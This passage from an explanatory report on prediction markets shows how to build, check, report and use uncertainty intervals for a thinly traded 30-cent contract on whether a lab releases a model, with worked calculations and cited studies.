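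Thin ladders have little money behind each contract, and some of their quotes are stale. Berg and colleagues' markets mostly lacked these weaknesses. Each had several hundred active traders, and the typical spread was at most slightly over a cent. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* lists the splitting of money across contract thresholds as a limitation of prediction markets. If Lab X's twelve traders spread their $2,000 over four deadlines, each contract has an average of $500 behind it, and some quotes will be older than the latest news.

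The other weakness is that a tiny order can set a limit for the whole ladder. If the September offer at 33 cents is for five contracts, the seller is risking only $3.35, but the offer lowers the top of the June range from 36% to 33%. A reader can guard against this by counting only offers of a meaningful size, say $100. If the next September offer is at 45 cents, the June range goes back to 24% to 36%.

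## Checking, reporting and using an interval

A weather service that forecasts a high of 14 to 18 degrees can check whether the next day's reading falls inside that range. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls this a coverage test, which compares how often intervals contain the truth with how often they are supposed to. The Lab X interval of 14% to 40% can't be checked this way, because on 30 June model Y will either be out or not. The outcome will be 0% or 100%, and nobody observes the probability itself.

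Without further assumptions, more data can't pin down a contract's true probability. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at 30 cents and 300 resolve Yes. Each may have had a 30% chance, or 300 may have been certain and 700 impossible, with traders unable to tell which were which. The records would look the same, so a method that has to be right in both cases must keep returning intervals that reach 0% or 100%. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a general version for cases that are never exactly alike. If every true probability is 30%, a 90% interval that is valid without assumptions must be at least 83 points wide on average, however many past cases it uses.

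Any narrower interval for Lab X therefore depends on an assumption, such as that Lab X resembles 40 earlier contracts. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) goes further and argues that single events have no true probability. On that view, a probability is the output of a prediction method, and it is useful if the predictions for a set of events add up to the number of those events that happen. Both views lead to testing intervals on groups of questions.

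Courts have already heard this argument about a tool that scores violent offenders' risk. The tool put 116 people in its fifth category, and 35% of them reoffended. Critics calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for "individual risk", and concluded that the tool was virtually meaningless for individuals. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, rejected the individual interval because estimating individual risks requires information about how members of the group differ. The critics' individual interval is what Wilson's formula gives for a sample of one person. The same calculation would give 2% to 90% for every contract priced at 30 cents, whatever its subject.

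### Three checks on groups of questions

One check is whether adjusted probabilities score better than raw prices. The assumed noise in a price sets the width of its interval and how far to pull the price towards the base rate. For Lab X, noise of 0.25 in log-odds gave an estimate of 28%, and noise of 1 gave 20%. A reader can choose the noise and the base rate using old questions, adjust the prices of newer ones, and see whether the adjusted or raw prices have the better Brier score once those questions resolve. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) shows a suitable method for comparing two forecasters, which is to take the difference in Brier score on each question both answered and put a bootstrap interval around the average difference. For AI questions, the bootstrap should resample events.

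Adjusting prices won't always improve the scores. According to Le's figures, Kalshi's sports prices are already close to calibrated in the last two days before the outcome, so there is little to correct, and a correction fitted to a small sample could make the scores worse.

Later prices provide another check. A price distorted by noise should move back as more people trade, so over the following weeks prices should change more for contracts with wide intervals than for those with narrow ones. This check can be used on questions that won't resolve until 2030. News also moves prices, so the two groups need similar prices and deadlines. Suppose news typically moves prices in both groups by 10 points, and the noise in log-odds is 0.5 for the wide group and 0.25 for the narrow group. Near 30%, the typical changes would be about 14.5 and 11.3 points if all the noise disappears. Telling them apart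 reliably would take about 125 contracts in each group.

A method from Angelini and De Angelis could sharpen this test. When they measured how far basketball prices drifted after a news event, they subtracted later changes in their benchmark so that fresh news didn't count as a correction. For AI questions, the benchmark could be an independent forecast that someone updates regularly. But thin prices can stay wrong. More than half of the random pushes on Manifold were still there 60 days later, and an error that nobody corrects would make a wide interval look too cautious. Last-trade prices can make an interval look too narrow, because bouncing between bid and ask looks like revision.

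The remaining check counts outcomes. Höltgen gives a simple rule for a set of interval forecasts: the number of Yes outcomes should lie between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. For 20 contracts that each have an interval of 14% to 40%, the sums are 2.8 and 8, so between 3 and 8 should resolve Yes. Two cautions apply:

- An interval of 0% to 100% always passes, so the result means little without the average width.
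- Luck matters in small sets. If all 20 contracts had a 30% chance, the count would still fall outside the range about 15% of the time. With 200 contracts that would almost never happen.

A frequency interval also shouldn't be compared directly with the next batch of results, because those results vary by chance too. The 9 Yes outcomes among 40 similar contracts gave an interval of 14% to 35% for the underlying frequency, but about 4 to 16 Yes outcomes in the next 40 contracts, or 10% to 40%, would be compatible with that interval.

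### How many questions a check needs

Suppose a market quotes 30% for a kind of question that really resolves Yes 20% of the time. The number of independent questions needed to detect the gap is

*n* = ((1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

where *p*₀ is the quoted probability and *p*₁ the true rate. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For Lab X's price:

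1. 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.898.
2. 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.336.
3. The sum, 1.234, divided by the gap of 0.10 is 12.34, and its square is about 150.

The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True rate when the price is 30% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 640 |
| 24% | about 440 |
| 20% | about 150 |
| 15% | about 65 |

With only 40 questions, a reader would detect a true rate of 20% a little over a quarter of the time.

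Showing that an adjusted figure beats the price takes even more questions. A forecast of 20% has a better Brier score than one of 30% only if the true rate is below 25%, so the comparison has to distinguish 20% from 25%, which takes about 500 questions. With 150, a reader could show that 30% is wrong but not that 20% is better.

Small samples also tempt people to report the most striking result. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) sorted 178 resolved Polymarket contracts into ten price bands. In the 20% to 30% band, only 12% of 33 contracts resolved Yes, which is 1.7 standard errors below the 25% implied by the price. This was the largest gap among the ten bands, and even if every band were calibrated, at least one would show a gap that large more than half the time. Pooling the bands is fairer. Across 160 contracts priced at 55% or less, the prices implied 60 Yes outcomes and 50 occurred, a shortfall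 that chance alone would produce fairly often.

AI questions fall well short of these numbers. Manifold has 4,215 resolved markets tagged "ai". If a tenth of them traded near 30% at the moment of interest, that leaves about 420, and if those came in groups of four that resolve together, they would amount to about 105 independent results. Those results would also come from several years in which AI changed a great deal. The real-money platforms had only dozens of AI markets by early 2026.

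Forecasting tests can avoid some of the dependence by including only one question per real-world event. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) did this and scored 144 questions on many subjects, at prices from 10% to 90%. If those prices were spread evenly, only about 18 would lie between 25% and 35%. A reader could test the 144 prices as a group, but would have too few questions to tell how often events priced near 30% happen, especially for AI questions.

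### The Lab X intervals side by side

The methods in the earlier sections gave these ranges for the same 30-cent contract:

| Method | Range | Kind and level | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid to ask | 24% to 36% | Price, no level | Between which prices is nobody trading now? |
| $500 spent on the waiting orders | 12% to 50% | Price, no level | How far could one enthusiast move the last trade? |
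| Price pulled towards a 15% base rate | 14% to 40% | Price, 90% | What price would a deep, well-informed market set? |
| Manski's bounds | 9% to 51% | Belief, worst case | What could these traders believe on average? |
| Bootstrap of twelve forecasts | 20% to 41% | Belief, 95% | What do people like these twelve believe on average? |
| 40 similar contracts, all independent | 14% to 35% | Frequency, 90% | How often do contracts like this resolve Yes? |
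| The same 40, from ten events | 9% to 49% | Frequency, 90% | The same, allowing for shared outcomes |

Averaging these ranges or taking only their overlap would be a mistake. Averaging the bid–ask range with Manski's bounds gives 16.5% to 43.5%, which describes neither the orders nor the traders. The bid–ask range and the first frequency interval overlap from 24% to 35%, but a price of 30 cents is compatible with a true frequency of 20%, which lies outside that overlap.

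Adding the ranges together would count some evidence twice, because the 14% to 40% interval already uses the $500 range for its noise figure. Squared errors can be added only when they are independent errors in the same quantity. An interval also needs to allow for errors that forecasters share. If 30% of the variance in the twelve forecasters' errors is common to all of them, their interval widens from 20% to 41% to 8% to 62%.

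Of these, the frequency interval is closest to what most readers want to know, but it applies to Lab X only if Lab X is a typical member of its group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns against assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. If a reader knows that Lab X's chips are late and that most of the other 40 labs had no such delay, the 24% average from those contracts is too high for Lab X.

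### A short reporting form

Seven lines are enough for someone else to judge a thin price. For Lab X, with invented dates and recent trades, they might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Price and time | Midpoint 30¢ at 14:00 UTC on 5 January; last trade 35¢ on 2 January |
| Bid and ask | 24¢ and 36¢ |
| Depth | $500 could move the last trade to 12¢ or 50¢ |
| Traders | 12 accounts, $2,000 traded in total |
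| Recent activity | Three trades worth $45 in the past week; none since the lab's statement on 4 January |
| Interval and kind | 14% to 40%, a 90% price interval, with a mean of 26% |
| Reference class | Past questions on whether a lab would release a named model within six months; 15% resolved Yes |

The form should include the mean because it isn't always the midpoint of the interval, which here is 27%. It should also give the reference class, the number of separate events it is based on, and whether the author chose the class before looking at the price.

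Someone who has trade records can also report what customers paid. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) defines the effective spread as twice the distance between the price of a trade and the midpoint at the time. In the earlier example, the 350 Lab X contracts cost an average of 37.7 cents each against a midpoint of 30, so the effective spread was 15.4 cents, compared with a displayed spread of 12 cents.

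A news story can report the interval in one sentence: "Twelve people have traded $2,000 on this question at around 30%, and the price in a busier market could plausibly be between 14% and 40%."

### When the width matters

As in the chip shipment example, the width of the interval makes no difference to a single bet at fixed odds. Suppose two readers both put the chance of release at 26% on average. One thinks it is equally likely to be 24% or 28%, and the other thinks it is equally likely to be 12% or 40%. If someone offers them a No contract for 70 cents, the first expects to make 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 cents and the second 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 cents. Risk aversion gives them no reason to bet differently either, because both face a 74% chance of gaining 30 cents and a 26% chance of losing 70. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert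 System* (2013) likewise advises ignoring the imprecision and using the mean when diagnosing one patient.

A hundred bets are different if the same mistake could affect all of them. Suppose both readers buy one No contract on each of 100 similar questions, and the chance is the same for every question. Depending on what that chance is, the first reader expects to make $2 or $6 in total, and the second expects to lose $10 or make $18. Both still average $4, but only the second reader risks losing money by misjudging the probability.

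#### Weighing a price against a model or an expert

Width matters most directly when a reader has another forecast. Suppose a model gives Lab X 45%, with an error of 0.5 in log-odds, and its mistakes are unrelated to the market's. Weighting each source by 1 over its variance gives:

| Noise in the 30% price | Weight on the price | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% |
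| 1 | 20% | 42% |

The best weight for the market price varies a lot across sets of resolved questions. *AIA Forecaster* fitted the blend of price and AI forecast that would have scored best. The price got a weight of 0.14 on one set of market questions (95% interval 0 to 0.58) and 0.67 on a set of liquid markets (0.53 to 0.80). In 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations, Dudley and Magdaleno found that the best blend by Brier score gave the market price no weight and used only the combined forecast of specialist models. Those 16 weeks came from one flu season, so they are close to a single event.

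Other comparisons favour the market. Every model that Tao and colleagues tested scored worse than the price. Even play-money prices can beat weak models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), individual language models had Brier scores about twice as bad as the price on Manifold, a play-money market, on the same date. For a thinly traded AI question, a sensible starting point is to give substantial weight to a forecaster with a good record on similar questions and little to a chatbot's unsupported guess.

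#### Deciding whether a move is news

Suppose the Lab X midpoint rises from 30 to 36 cents overnight. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 4.5 cents, as in the earlier price-history example, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 6.4 cents, so a six-cent rise could easily be noise. If real news typically moves the price by 3 cents a day, the share of a move worth following is 3²/(3² + 6.4²), or about 18%, which would raise the estimate by about one point.

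With half a cent of noise, the same formula gives about 95%. Price changes in busy markets do carry information. Angelini and De Angelis found that changes in Kalshi's basketball prices in the 24 hours before a game strongly predicted the winner.

#### Paying for information or for a better market

Suppose a company can spend $10,000 preparing its product for model Y and would gain $40,000 if the model came out in time. At 26%, preparing is worth 0.26 × $40,000 − $10,000 = $400. Now suppose research could reveal which of a reader's two figures is right:

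- **Narrow range:** at 28% the company prepares and expects $1,200, and at 24% it doesn't. The average is $600, so the research is worth $200.
- **Wide range:** at 40% the company prepares and expects $6,000, and at 12% it doesn't. The average is $3,000, so the research is worth $2,600.

The width matters here because the break-even chance of 25% lies inside both ranges. If the company stood to gain $400,000, it would prepare even at 12%, so the research would be worth nothing for either range.

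The company could instead subsidise the market by funding an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic rule. A trader who knows that the chance is 40% and moves the price there from 30% expects to earn 0.0226 × *b*, so *b* has to be about 8,900 to make the trade worth $200 to a specialist. The company would then risk losing about $10,700, because if the release happens, whoever buys first on the announcement can collect most of that sum. Paying the specialist $200 directly is much cheaper if the company knows whom to ask. A subsidy makes more sense when the company doesn't know whom to ask, and when the interval is wide enough that a stranger might find a large error to correct.
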